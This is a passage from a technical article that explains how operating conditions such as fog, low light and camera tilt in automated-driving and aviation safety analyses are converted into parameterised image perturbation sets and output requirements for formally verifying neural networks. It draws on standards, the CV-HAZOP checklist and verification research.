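# Turning Environmental Operating Conditions into Image Perturbation Sets for Neural Network Verification

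## What is a semantic perturbation specification, and why is a limit on pixel changes not enough?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs. For a network that reads camera images, an input is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A 32 by 32 pixel colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network uses this list to compute a score for each possible answer, such as each type of traffic sign, and the system reports the answer with the highest score.

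People who assess the safety of such a system describe changes in phrases like "low sun ahead" or "camera tilted in its mount" rather than as pixel changes. These phrases come from the system's operational design domain (ODD) and from hazard analysis. The ODD is the set of conditions, such as road or runway type, weather, light and traffic, in which the developer intends the system to operate. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways in which a system or its environment can lead to harm. A proof cannot start from a phrase, so a semantic perturbation specification replaces the phrase with a mathematical set. This set contains all the images that a formula produces from one captured image as a few numbers, such as the amount of extra light or the angle of tilt, vary over stated ranges.

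### The query and the pixel ball

A verifier checks whether a network's output f(x) satisfies a property P for every image x in a set C. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) presents this in terms of the pre-condition and post-condition of ordinary program verification. The field's annual competition uses the same form, with each task consisting of a network, a pre-condition, a post-condition and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For a classifier, P usually requires the correct class to keep the highest score. The verifier either proves that P holds for every image in C, returns a counterexample (an image in C for which P fails), or runs out of time or precision without reaching an answer.

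Most research takes C to be a pixel ball. Starting from a reference image x₀, the unperturbed image that the camera captured, the ball of radius ε contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε:

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

When each pixel value may change by up to the same fixed amount, the allowed images form an l-infinity ball, which is a box with one dimension per pixel value. Each value can change independently of the others. This suits some disturbances well, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives sensor noise as one reason to care about local robustness.

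### How a verifier bounds an output

No computer can try every image in a continuous set, so most verifiers use bound propagation: they compute, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot leave for any input in the set. A toy example has all the main features. Take an image of two pixels with reference values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and a network with a single ReLU, a standard component that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero:

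h = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5)

y = x₂ − h

Let P be the requirement that y stays above 0. On the reference image h is 0 and y is 0.3, so P holds. Now suppose a change in the light adds the same amount k to both pixels, where k can range from −0.2 to 0.2.

The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest values at each step. The first pixel runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so h runs from 0 to 0.2. The second pixel runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so y lies between 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The lower limit is negative, so the verifier can conclude nothing. That limit combines the darkest second pixel, which needs k = −0.2, with the largest h, which needs k = +0.2, and no single k gives both.

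Splitting the range of k at 0 fixes this. For k between −0.2 and 0, h is 0 and x₂ is at least 0.1, so y is at least 0.1. For k between 0 and 0.2, x₂ is at least 0.3 and h is at most 0.2, so y is also at least 0.1. Both halves satisfy P, so the whole range does. Splitting helps because pairing extremes that never occur together loosens the bounds less when the range is narrower. The ReLU is also linear on each half, so the bounds don't have to allow for its kink.

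A better method tracks the dependence on k. Over the full range, h never rises above the straight line 0.5k + 0.1, and x₂ = 0.3 + k, so y ≥ 0.2 + 0.5k, which is at least 0.1. This proves P without splitting. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced an early version of this method in a tool that ran on average 200 times faster than the solver-based methods of the time. In a real network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs accumulate over thousands of ReLUs, so verifiers still have to split either the input ranges or the ReLUs themselves. Ladner and colleagues found that the best tools of 2026 use graphics processors both to propagate linear bounds and to keep splitting whatever remains undecided. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track.

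A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when some input in the set violates it. Bound propagation is sound because each step may widen the limits but never cuts off a reachable value. However, the widened limits may prevent it from proving a true property, as happened in the first attempt on the toy network. Complete methods avoid this by computing exact limits, though *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) notes that they usually need more computation and scale less well.

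A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound in theory. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted 206 hidden counterexamples in specially trained networks and found bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 1 incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer with a known bug in its counterexample output. Rounding can also cause errors, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while deployed networks use floating point. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines this gap. Better engineering can reduce these problems, but it can't correct a set C that contains the wrong images.

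### What is wrong with the ball

Brightening an image by 0.2 raises every pixel value by 0.2, except those capped at 1. The smallest pixel ball that contains the brightened image therefore has radius 0.2, and it contains many other images too. In the toy example, the network is safe against every change of light in the range, but the ball also contains the image (0.7, 0.1), for which h = 0.2 and y = −0.1. This image is a real counterexample for the ball, so splitting cannot remove it. However, no uniform change of light produces it, because one pixel has brightened while its neighbour has darkened.

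With 3,072 values the mismatch is much larger. The ball has 2³⁰⁷² corners, where every value has moved up or down by the full 0.2. Uniform brightening is one corner and uniform darkening is another. Nearly all the others look like the reference image under heavy static, which a change in light alone would not produce. In some images in the ball, the object has even disappeared. Suppose a faded road marking has brightness 0.6 and the asphalt around it 0.45. Both can move to 0.525 within the ball, which erases the marking, whereas uniform brightening would preserve the difference of 0.15. If the network then stops detecting a marking in the erased image, its output is correct, but the verifier will count it as a violation.

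Verifiers also cannot handle balls of radius 0.2. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Ladner and colleagues list one such network that classifies 83.54% of test images correctly and is certified on 66.04% at radius 2/255. The corresponding network for radius 8/255 classifies 57.19% correctly and is certified on 35.49%. A radius of 0.2 is 51/255, more than six times 8/255.

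The largest possible ball lets every pixel take any value from 0 to 1. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) discuss this case for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint from a camera image. They observe that verification over the full range always yields counterexamples, which experts reject because the images are so far from anything seen in practice (some have no texture at all). Enlarging the set until it is sure to include the real images can therefore produce failures that nobody can act on. The observation does not show that a small ball around one image is useless, because it concerns only the full pixel range.

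Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a paper on camera movement, that a large enough ball might contain the images a transformation produces, but it drops the constraints that define the transformation, so the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness. Their sketch of image space correctly places small changes of brightness and hue inside the ball, but the ball also contains images that those changes can't produce, and these extra images cause the problem.

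The competition benchmark MetaRoom involves the same loss. It starts from one unknown, a camera's shift along one axis or rotation about one axis, but keeps only the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. This replaces one unknown with 5,376 independent ones. The movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) points out that real corruptions combine noise that affects each pixel separately with distortions that affect neighbouring pixels together. A ball is still a sensible set for the noise, but it is the wrong one for haze or evening light.

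### A formula with few unknowns

The alternative is to describe the change itself. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the general form. Let g(x, k) be a function that takes a reference image x and a short list of parameters k = (k₁, …, k_d), and returns a changed image. Let each parameter have an allowed range. The perturbation set is then

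C = { g(x, k) : every kⱼ lies in its range }.

For brightness b and contrast c, g multiplies each pixel value by 1 + c, adds b, and clips the result to the range [0, 1]. The pixel ball is a special case of a semantic specification, with one parameter for every pixel value.

To verify such a set, Mohapatra and colleagues place g in front of the network as extra layers. The combined function takes k as its input and returns the scores, with the reference image held constant. A verifier built for pixel balls can process this function without special rules for light or colour, if it can bound the operations in g. The input now has two unknowns instead of 3,072.

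They measured the gain by running pixel-based verification on the same changes. For this baseline, they converted each colour change into limits on pixel values, first with one radius for the whole image and then with a separate radius for each pixel. The table gives results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The last entry in each row is the average change at which a grid search found an actual failure. The other entries each give the largest change for which the method could prove that the correct class scores higher than a randomly chosen other class, averaged over test images. Hue runs on a scale from 0 to 6, and saturation and lightness from 0 to 1.

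| Change | Pixel limits, one radius | Pixel limits, radius per pixel | g before the network | g with splitting | Failure found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.0067 | 0.046 | 0.395 | 1.794 | 1.964 |
| Saturation | 0.0035 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.0010 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

For lightness, the better of the two pixel-based methods can prove robustness only up to 0.002, while the true limit is between 0.273 and 0.303 on average. Nearly all of the apparent fragility came from how the set of perturbed images was described. The networks were small even for 2019 and classified only 60 to 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so these figures don't show how robust current systems are, but later work shows the same pattern. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) reports that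 a parameterised description of blur yields proofs on benchmarks where the baseline yields none.

Having few unknowns also makes splitting practical. Halving the range of one parameter gives two pieces, while halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values gives 2³⁰⁷². *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) describes a drastic loss of efficiency as the number of inputs grows. Even a single parameter can require many pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues show that one pass of linear bounds cannot prove P for a set without also proving it for every pixel-by-pixel average of images in the set. If an image rotates through a wide angle, some of those averages can belong to another class, and a single pass must then fail however good the network is. Their first attempts at rotation needed around 40,000 pieces.

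Testing a grid of angles, however fine, cannot replace a proof, because a network that passes at 30° and at 30.00009° may still fail at an angle in between.

All this takes g as given. Seshia and colleagues describe the step from a scene to its pixels as "rendering" and leave open how to characterise it. Brightness has a short formula, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) remarks that a simple expression for snow would be hard to find. The range of k is also hard to obtain, because "fog" in a list of operating conditions comes with no number that a verifier could use. And a proof over g(x, k) covers exactly the images that the formula can produce, whereas a camera on a foggy road records the actual effects of the fog, the headlights and the lens. Any such specification therefore raises two questions: how someone obtained g and the range of k from the condition named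 in the safety analysis, and whether real images of that condition lie inside the set.

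## Which conditions does an analysis of the operating environment name, and in what form?

Conditions such as fog, low sun or a tilted camera enter a safety analysis through the operational design domain (ODD) description and hazard analysis. An ODD entry can be a number with a unit, such as a rainfall limit in millimetres per hour, while an entry in a hazard list is usually a phrase without a number, such as "light source is too strong".

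### The ODD description

For automated driving, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published an early set of headings for these descriptions as PAS 1883. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the ODD into scenery (roads, junctions, buildings), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light, radio connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, is the international standard that grew out of PAS 1883, and it uses the same three divisions. BSI (2025) then made PAS 1883 a guide to applying the ISO standard. The figures below come from the 2020 edition.

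The table shows how a developer following that edition describes the conditions that matter most to a camera.

| Condition | How the developer states it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Intensity in mm/h, with the time and area over which it is averaged | Number |
| Snowfall | Light, moderate or heavy, with boundaries at a visibility of 1 km and 0.5 km | Category with numerical edges |
| Airborne particles | Marine spray, mist or fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, volcanic ash | Category, with an optical range in metres where useful |
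| Daylight | Elevation of the sun as a range in degrees; sun in front, behind, left or right | Number and category |
| Cloud | Clear, partly cloudy or overcast | Category |
| Road surface | Icy, flooded, wet, snow-covered, contaminated and others, including mirage | Category |

Khastgir notes that rainfall varies over seconds and over distances of tens of metres, so the rain at the vehicle can be much heavier than the average. Suppose a developer sets an ODD limit of 7.6 mm/h, averaged over a minute. A camera exposes an image in a small fraction of a second, so it may capture a burst far heavier than 7.6 mm/h while the vehicle is still inside its ODD. A perturbation set capped at 7.6 mm/h would then leave out images that the ODD allows.

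Categories cause a different problem, because two documents can define the same word differently. In Khastgir's optional bands, rain is moderate between 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h and heavy between 7.6 and 50 mm/h. The Association for Standardization of Automation and Measuring Systems (ASAM), an industry body that develops data formats for vehicle testing, has its own ODD language. An example for that language defined heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm/h with 2 mm drops is therefore moderate in Khastgir's bands but heavy in ASAM's example. Developers don't have to use either definition, so "heavy rain" in an ODD has no fixed meaning until the developer adds the numbers.

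Under PAS 1883, a developer who describes the ODD at a high level must comply with everything below that level, mentioned or not. A developer who permits "particulates" without further detail has therefore accepted volcanic ash as well as mist. Any later claim to have verified the system for airborne particles would have to cover all five kinds, which differ in colour, particle size and how they scatter light.

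Some ODDs also contain rules that make the limit on one condition depend on another. Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph when it is dry but only at 40 mph in rain. A perturbation set from the previous section cannot express such a rule, because it gives each parameter an independent range. If one parameter represents the motion blur caused by speed and another represents rain, ranges that cover every permitted case also include the blur of 70 mph combined with rain, which the ODD forbids. The verifier might then report a failure that the vehicle's rules already prevent. The analyst can avoid this by verifying a dry set with the full range of blur and a wet set with a smaller one.

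On 3 April 2025, ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format meant to let software handle rules of this kind. It provides a common data model for ODDs, with rules for including and excluding conditions, and developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in text formats such as YAML. In the concept paper that preceded the release, ASAM required every situation to fall either inside or outside the ODD. It also wanted to keep a condition ("rain") separate from the quantities that measure it (rain rate, drop size) and to make units compulsory. An ODD written this way is a mathematical set, as a verifier's input must be, but its elements are situations in the world, measured in units such as millimetres of rain per hour and degrees of sun elevation.

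No such description is complete. ISO distinguishes the ODD, the conditions the developer designed the system for, from the target operational domain, the conditions the vehicle will meet where it is deployed, and accepts that in practice the ODD never covers every occurrence in the target domain. The standard does not cover monitoring whether a vehicle is inside its ODD at a given moment. These taxonomies also largely omit the camera. ISO 34503 leaves vehicle-internal aspects to an informative annex, and the environmental headings of PAS 1883 have no entry for sensor noise, a dirty lens or a mount that has slipped by a degree.

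### An ODD from aviation

An ODD for runway landing is much closer to what a verifier needs. It is built on LARD, a public collection of runway images for training systems that find the runway during a landing approach. The ODD gives the camera's position and orientation with six pose parameters, each with a permitted range. The three position parameters are the aircraft's distance from the runway along the approach track and two angles that measure how far it is to the side of the runway and how far above it. The other three are yaw, pitch and roll, which give its orientation.

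These six numbers, the runway's dimensions and the lens properties determine the position of each runway corner in the image through projective geometry. This ODD therefore provides numerical ranges and most of a formula for computing the image. However, it excludes adverse weather. The pose parameters can describe an approach that is too steep or banked to one side, but they cannot describe haze, so a proof over the six ranges would not cover it.

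### What hazard analysis adds

An ODD lists the conditions that a system has to cope with, but not how each one could make it fail. ISO 21448 addresses this for road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs even though every component works as designed. Its central term is the triggering condition, an environmental condition that causes unsafe behaviour without any fault. Low sun is a typical example. Even when the lens and sensor work properly, glare can hide a pedestrian, so the network detects no one on the road.

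Safety engineers have long used the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, to find such conditions systematically. Analysts divide a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". For a pipe, combining "less" with "flow" might suggest a blockage. The guide words are meant to make analysts consider deviations that would not otherwise occur to them.

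In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They modelled seeing as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches an observer (the camera), which turns it into data for an algorithm. They counted anything that causes information to be lost along the way as a hazard. This definition is broader than in the rest of safety engineering, where a hazard is something that can lead to harm. An overexposed patch of sky is a hazard in their list even if nothing depends on it, so a developer has to work out which entries could trigger unsafe behaviour in a particular system.

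Zendel and colleagues turned these five stages into the seven "locations" of their analysis by splitting the camera into optics and electronics and adding a location for interactions between objects. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. The analysis uses the seven standard basic guide words and ten more that cover space and time, such as "close", "behind" and "faster".

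Three entries show how a guide word leads to an effect on the image:

- **Light source, intensity, "more".** The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* interprets this as a light source that is too strong. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the objects it falls on.
- **Medium, transparency, "less".** The air is optically thicker than expected, so less light gets through and contrast falls. The checklist names two hazards: mismatches, because an algorithm has less contrast to work with, and underexposure.
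- **Camera electronics, exposure, "less".** The exposure is shorter than expected and the sensor captures less light. Details are lost in the dark parts of the image. This example comes from the excerpt that Zendel and colleagues printed in their paper.

The checklist is organised by cause, whereas a perturbation set describes effects on the image. Thick air and a short exposure are separate entries at separate locations, yet both can darken an image, and one brightness parameter might represent part of each. A single combination of guide word and parameter can also cover several effects. "More" and "particles" have entries for scattered light that makes objects hard to recognise, particles that an algorithm mistakes for texture, and large particles that it mistakes for objects. A haze formula can describe the scattered light but not the large particles, which appear as separate things in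 the image.

Low sun is the clearest example of what the checklist adds to an ODD. In the ODD, a developer can record low sun as a range of sun elevations with the sun in front of the vehicle. The corresponding checklist entries for a light source in front of the observer list overexposure of parts of the image, reflections inside the optics, virtual rays, and blooming (light spilling over from a saturated area into its surroundings). A formula that adds the same amount to every pixel produces none of these as a local effect. An analyst with only the ODD entry might well choose that formula, because more light suggests a brighter image.

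### How the list was made, and how far to trust it

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Several people worked through each combination independently and then compared their results, with at least three of the paper's authors covering each location. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in a short article on the method that the work took nine computer vision experts one year. The first version had 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because the reviewers found several meanings for some combinations, although they found none for others.

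The list therefore depends on what a small group could imagine, and the guide words only reduce the chance that the group overlooked something. The checklist marks several combinations as "missing", including periodic spatial variation in a light source's position. Zendel and colleagues planned to extend the list with experience from systems in use.

They also tested whether the entries matter in practice, using stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates depth by finding the same point in two images. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries and judged 552 inapplicable to the task and 106 impossible to decide from the existing test images, which left 289. They then searched three standard image collections for examples of these. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of the 289 hazards, about a quarter. The other two contained 57 and 34.

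Next, the researchers ran six stereo algorithms and compared the error rate in the areas the experts had marked with the rate over the whole image. The rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high, depending on the algorithm and the collection. When the researchers shifted the marked areas to random places in the image, the error rate returned to about the average, so the small size of the areas alone does not explain the difference.

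This is decent evidence that the method finds real difficulties, but it covers only part of the list. None of the six algorithms was a neural network, and the KITTI results were erratic because more than half of the reference depth values were missing. More importantly, many effects of the medium and the sensor did not occur in any of the three collections. Most of the hazards the experts found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or objects hiding one another. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the list has the right entries for fog or sensor noise.

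Many entries also cannot be represented as a perturbation of a single image. For example, a flickering lamp can make brightness vary from one image to the next. A range of brightness values covers each image separately, but not the failure of an algorithm that compares consecutive images, which the checklist includes as a separate hazard.

### What the standards on robustness ask for

Several documents connect such conditions to the testing of neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, which include verifiers. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 21448. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to define an ODD for the machine-learning part of a system and to verify that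 the trained model is robust in adverse conditions.

All three have to apply to many different systems, so a developer who follows them still has to find a formula and a parameter range for a particular camera in a particular kind of weather.

### From words and units to pixels

The two kinds of analysis partly complement each other. The hazard list supplies a mechanism, such as loss of contrast in thick air, which suggests what the function g from the previous section should do. The ODD can supply a limit, such as the shortest permitted optical range, which suggests a bound on g's parameter. But the limit is in physical units, and converting it to pixel values takes information that neither analysis contains.

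Fog is the simplest case. Khastgir measures it by the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5% of its original strength. Suppose the ODD permits fog with an optical range of 100 metres, and the fog is uniform. Light from an object 100 metres away then arrives at 5% of its strength, compared with 22% (the square root of 0.05) from 50 metres and 74% from 10 metres. The same fog nearly hides a distant sign but has much less effect on the car in front. Turning "100 metres" into a change of pixel values therefore requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows, which a single photograph does not record. The calculation also leaves out the daylight that the fog scatters into the lens, which makes a foggy scene pale rather than dark.

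The effect of light levels on the image depends even more on the camera. PAS 1883 treats an illuminance above 2,000 lux as day and below 1 lux as night. If a camera has fixed settings and pixel values proportional to the light it receives, a white surface that just reaches the maximum value of 1 at 2,000 lux would have the value 0.0005 at 1 lux. That is about an eighth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so the picture would be black. Real cameras avoid this by exposing for longer, which blurs anything that moves, and by amplifying the signal, which makes noise more visible. An ODD entry about light can therefore become a specification of blur and noise, with hardly any change in average brightness, and the amounts of blur and noise depend on the camera's exposure control.

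Rain is even harder to express as an image perturbation, because a rate in mm/h does not determine the camera's exposure time or the sizes of the drops. A drop falling at 6 metres per second leaves a streak 6 centimetres long during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, but only 6 millimetres long during a thousandth. The rate also does not determine how much water lies on the road or clings to the lens, and both may change the image more than the falling drops do. A developer who has limited the ODD to 7.6 mm/h therefore still has no formula with a parameter to which that limit could apply.

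## How does a named condition become a bounded set of images?

An analyst who starts from a word such as "fog" or "dusk" has six decisions to make before a verifier can begin:

1. Locate the condition in the imaging chain, which runs from the light source through the air and the lens to the sensor and the camera's processing.
2. Choose the physical quantity that varies, such as visibility in metres or tilt in degrees.
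3. Write down how that quantity changes each pixel value. This formula is the function g.
4. Convert the physical range into a range for g's parameter.
5. Fix the order in which the effects apply, if there are several.
6. State the required output, the property P that must hold over the whole set.

### Fog, from metres to pixels

Fog between the object and the lens weakens the light from the object and adds scattered daylight, called airlight.

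In 1924 Koschmieder described how the contrast between an object and the horizon sky falls with distance. Applied to a pixel, his law becomes

pixel = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the pixel's value in clear air, A is the airlight's value, d is the distance to the object in metres, and β measures how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. A fraction t of the object's light reaches the camera, and airlight makes up the remaining 1 − t, called the haze fraction. The formula can also be written as A + (J − A)t, so fog multiplies the difference between the object and the fog behind it by t.

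The physical quantity in an ODD is usually visibility (V), which Koschmieder defined as the distance at which a black object's contrast with the sky falls to 2%, the lowest contrast he thought an eye could detect. Setting the remaining contrast, exp(−βV), to 0.02 gives an extinction coefficient of β = 3.912/V, which is 0.0196 per metre for a visibility of 200 metres.

The analyst first has to find out which definition of visibility the ODD uses. The World Meteorological Organization's guide chapter *Measurement of Visibility* lists proposed contrast thresholds from 0.77% to 20%. Aviation uses 5%, because runway markings contrast less with the ground around them than a dark object does with the sky. The meteorological optical range, which Khastgir uses for ODDs, is also based on 5% and gives β ≈ 3/V. Weather stations report this range too, and the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes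 it as only approximately equal to visibility judged by contrast. Putting an optical range into the formula for a 2% threshold makes the fog about 30% too dense.

The table shows both conversions for a stated visibility of 200 metres. The last column shows how a dark object with J = 0.2 appears through the fog, using the 2% threshold and an airlight of 0.8.

| Distance | Haze fraction, 2% threshold | Haze fraction, 5% threshold | Pixel value of the dark object |
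|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 50 m | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 100 m | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The simplest encoding of fog uses one haze fraction h for the whole image and turns every pixel into J(1 − h) + Ah. This encoding cannot produce these values. Two equally dark cars, one at 10 metres and one at 100 metres, keep equal pixel values under a single h, whatever h and A are, but in the fog they differ by 0.41. The foggy image therefore lies outside the uniform set, even if h can range up to 1. A uniform haze model can contain this fog only if everything in view is at the same distance or already has the colour of the fog.

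It is better to supply the distance d for every pixel than to give each pixel its own haze fraction. With the distances known, β is again the only unknown, and its value sets the right amount of haze everywhere. Separate haze fractions would also cover the foggy image, but they would admit images in which the foreground has vanished and the distance is clear. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses per-pixel distances to add fog to real street photographs. It treats the fog as uniform, which it concedes is a strong assumption, but argues that the resulting images still approximate real fog well if the distances are accurate.

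Accurate distances are hard to get from one camera. *SynFog* (2024) notes that faulty depth maps leave holes and sudden jumps in synthetic fog. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate depth from the image. Because β and d enter the formula only as a product, underestimating every distance by 20% has the same effect as making the fog 20% too thin. A wider range of β can cover that error. But if the estimate is right for the road and 20% short for a truck, no single β gives the correct haze for both.

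The airlight, A, also needs a range. At 100 metres in this fog it has a weight of 86% in the pixel value, so changing A from 0.7 to 0.9 raises that value by 0.17. A reasonable fog specification for the example therefore varies β from 0 to 0.0196 and A over the sky brightnesses that the ODD permits, with a fixed depth map for each reference image.

WMO states that Koschmieder's law requires light to scatter equally in all horizontal directions and illumination to be even along the whole line of sight. Headlights in fog at night violate the second requirement because they light the nearest droplets most. WMO also advises more care with the optical range when rain, snow or blowing sand reduces visibility, so an analyst can't simply reuse the same formula for every type of particle in an ODD.

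Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried Koschmieder's formula in *Testing Between the Test Cases* but abandoned it. They were verifying networks that steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Over the road area, the formula reproduced the simulator's fog with an R² of 0.848, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so a good match in pixels does not guarantee a match in the network's behaviour. The comparison does not show which fog is closer to real fog, because the simulator's fog is also computer-generated.

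### Darkness and the camera's exposure control

Automatic exposure compensates for falling light, so an image does not darken in proportion to the drop in lux. A pixel's value before processing is roughly proportional to illuminance × exposure time × gain, where gain is the amplification of the sensor's signal. When the light drops to a sixteenth, the camera can restore the picture's brightness by raising exposure time and gain by a combined factor of 16, which adds blur, noise or both.

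Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, darkened daylight driving images in steps called stops, each of which halves the light. They let a simulated camera amplify the signal up to 16 times, which makes up for four stops. A detector trained on ordinary camera images kept 87% of its accuracy score down to three stops. It kept 36% at six stops and 18% at seven. They suspect that the real camera could adjust by more than their 16-fold limit, so in practice accuracy may not drop until the light is lower.

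The sensor settings allow a rough calculation of what the verifier's set should contain. A pixel saturates at 10,000 electrons, and reading it out adds noise of about 5 electrons. In good light, a half-bright pixel collects 5,000 electrons. Because light arrives randomly, that count varies by about its square root, 71 electrons, or 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 1. With four stops less light, the pixel collects 312 electrons with total noise of about 18. Sixteenfold gain restores the average value to 0.5 but raises the noise to 0.029, about four times its level in good light.

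The effect on blur is just as large if the camera lengthens its exposure instead. In the road recordings that Feng and Zhou used, a typical object moves 4.5 pixels in 33 milliseconds, so its blur is about 0.3 pixels long in a 2-millisecond exposure and 4.4 pixels long in a 32-millisecond exposure.

A camera's control software determines how it balances exposure time and gain. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between sharp motion, low noise, and detail in shadows and highlights. The controller in *JOCA* (2025), which optimises camera hardware and control together, picks lower gain when noise is high and shorter exposures when motion blur is the bigger problem. As with speed and rain in an ODD, independent ranges for blur and noise would include combinations that never occur, such as the blur and noise from a long exposure at full gain in daylight. The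 analyst can avoid this by treating the light level as the unknown and computing exposure time and gain from it with the camera's control rule.

Brightness still matters when the light changes faster than the camera's exposure control can adjust. In Feng and Zhou's simulated drive out of a tunnel, 35% of the camera's pixels saturated as the exit filled the view, and the exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later. At 30 images per second, that is about a dozen overexposed images, which need their own set.

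Night changes a scene's brightness unevenly. In the simulator that Ghalan and colleagues used, the car's headlights come on when the sun is below the horizon. About a quarter of the pixels get brighter while the rest get darker, so no single brightness change can produce both effects.

### The order of effects

Fog changes the light before it reaches the lens, and the sensor adds noise afterwards, so a formula for both has to apply the haze first. If an analyst adds the noise first, the haze step scales down the noise along with the rest of the pixel, by a factor of 0.14 at 100 metres in the fog above. The set then has only about a seventh of the real noise in the parts of the image where the network has the least contrast to work with.

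The camera's processing causes a similar problem. Before storing an image, a camera usually applies a curve to the brightness values so that dark tones get more of the available range. Koschmieder's law describes light, so it applies to the values before the curve. For example, suppose an object is stored as 0.2, airlight is stored as 0.8 and the haze fraction is one half. Mixing the stored values gives 0.5, but undoing the standard sRGB curve, mixing the light and reapplying the curve gives 0.60.

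Feng and Zhou simulate darkness in the physical order in which a camera forms an image. They first convert the stored image back to a scale proportional to light, then reduce the number of photons, draw the random noise, apply the gain, and convert the result to an 8-bit image. This method is still imperfect when it starts from a captured photograph, because the photograph already contains the noise and exposure from when it was taken.

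### The required output

A classifier is usually required to keep its answer unchanged, but in fog this requirement stops making sense beyond some distance. With a visibility of 200 metres and the 2% threshold, a dark sign 200 metres away differs from the fog around it by 0.012, or three steps of an 8-bit image. Failing to report that sign is not an error, so the analyst should either leave such images out or require a different output, such as a poor-visibility warning.

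For a network that controls something, the analyst can derive the requirement from the vehicle. The lanes in Ghalan and colleagues' study are 3.5 metres wide and the car is 2.164 metres wide, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error Δδ, in radians, moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

after T seconds, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. With v = 8.94 metres per second, L = 3.005 metres and T = 1.85 seconds, the car uses up its 0.668 metres when the steering is off by 0.0120 of its full range of 70 degrees, or 0.84 degrees. This number is the limit in P.

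The value of T is the weakest part of this derivation. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane on their highway, then used the same value for a second road. The exact value matters little on the highway, where their verdicts stay the same across a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end.

They also had to limit the average error along the route instead of the error on the worst single image. A limit on the worst image rejected networks that drove cleanly, because a brief error that soon reverses barely moves the car. They measured error against the network's own steering in clear weather, not against correct steering. P therefore restricts only the harm that the weather adds, and a network that already steers badly in clear weather could satisfy it.

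Once the analyst has g and P, writing them down for the verifier is routine. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes its requirements in VNN-LIB as bounds on the controller's actions. VNN-LIB is a text format that accepts a lower and upper bound for each network input and output.

### Where the range comes from

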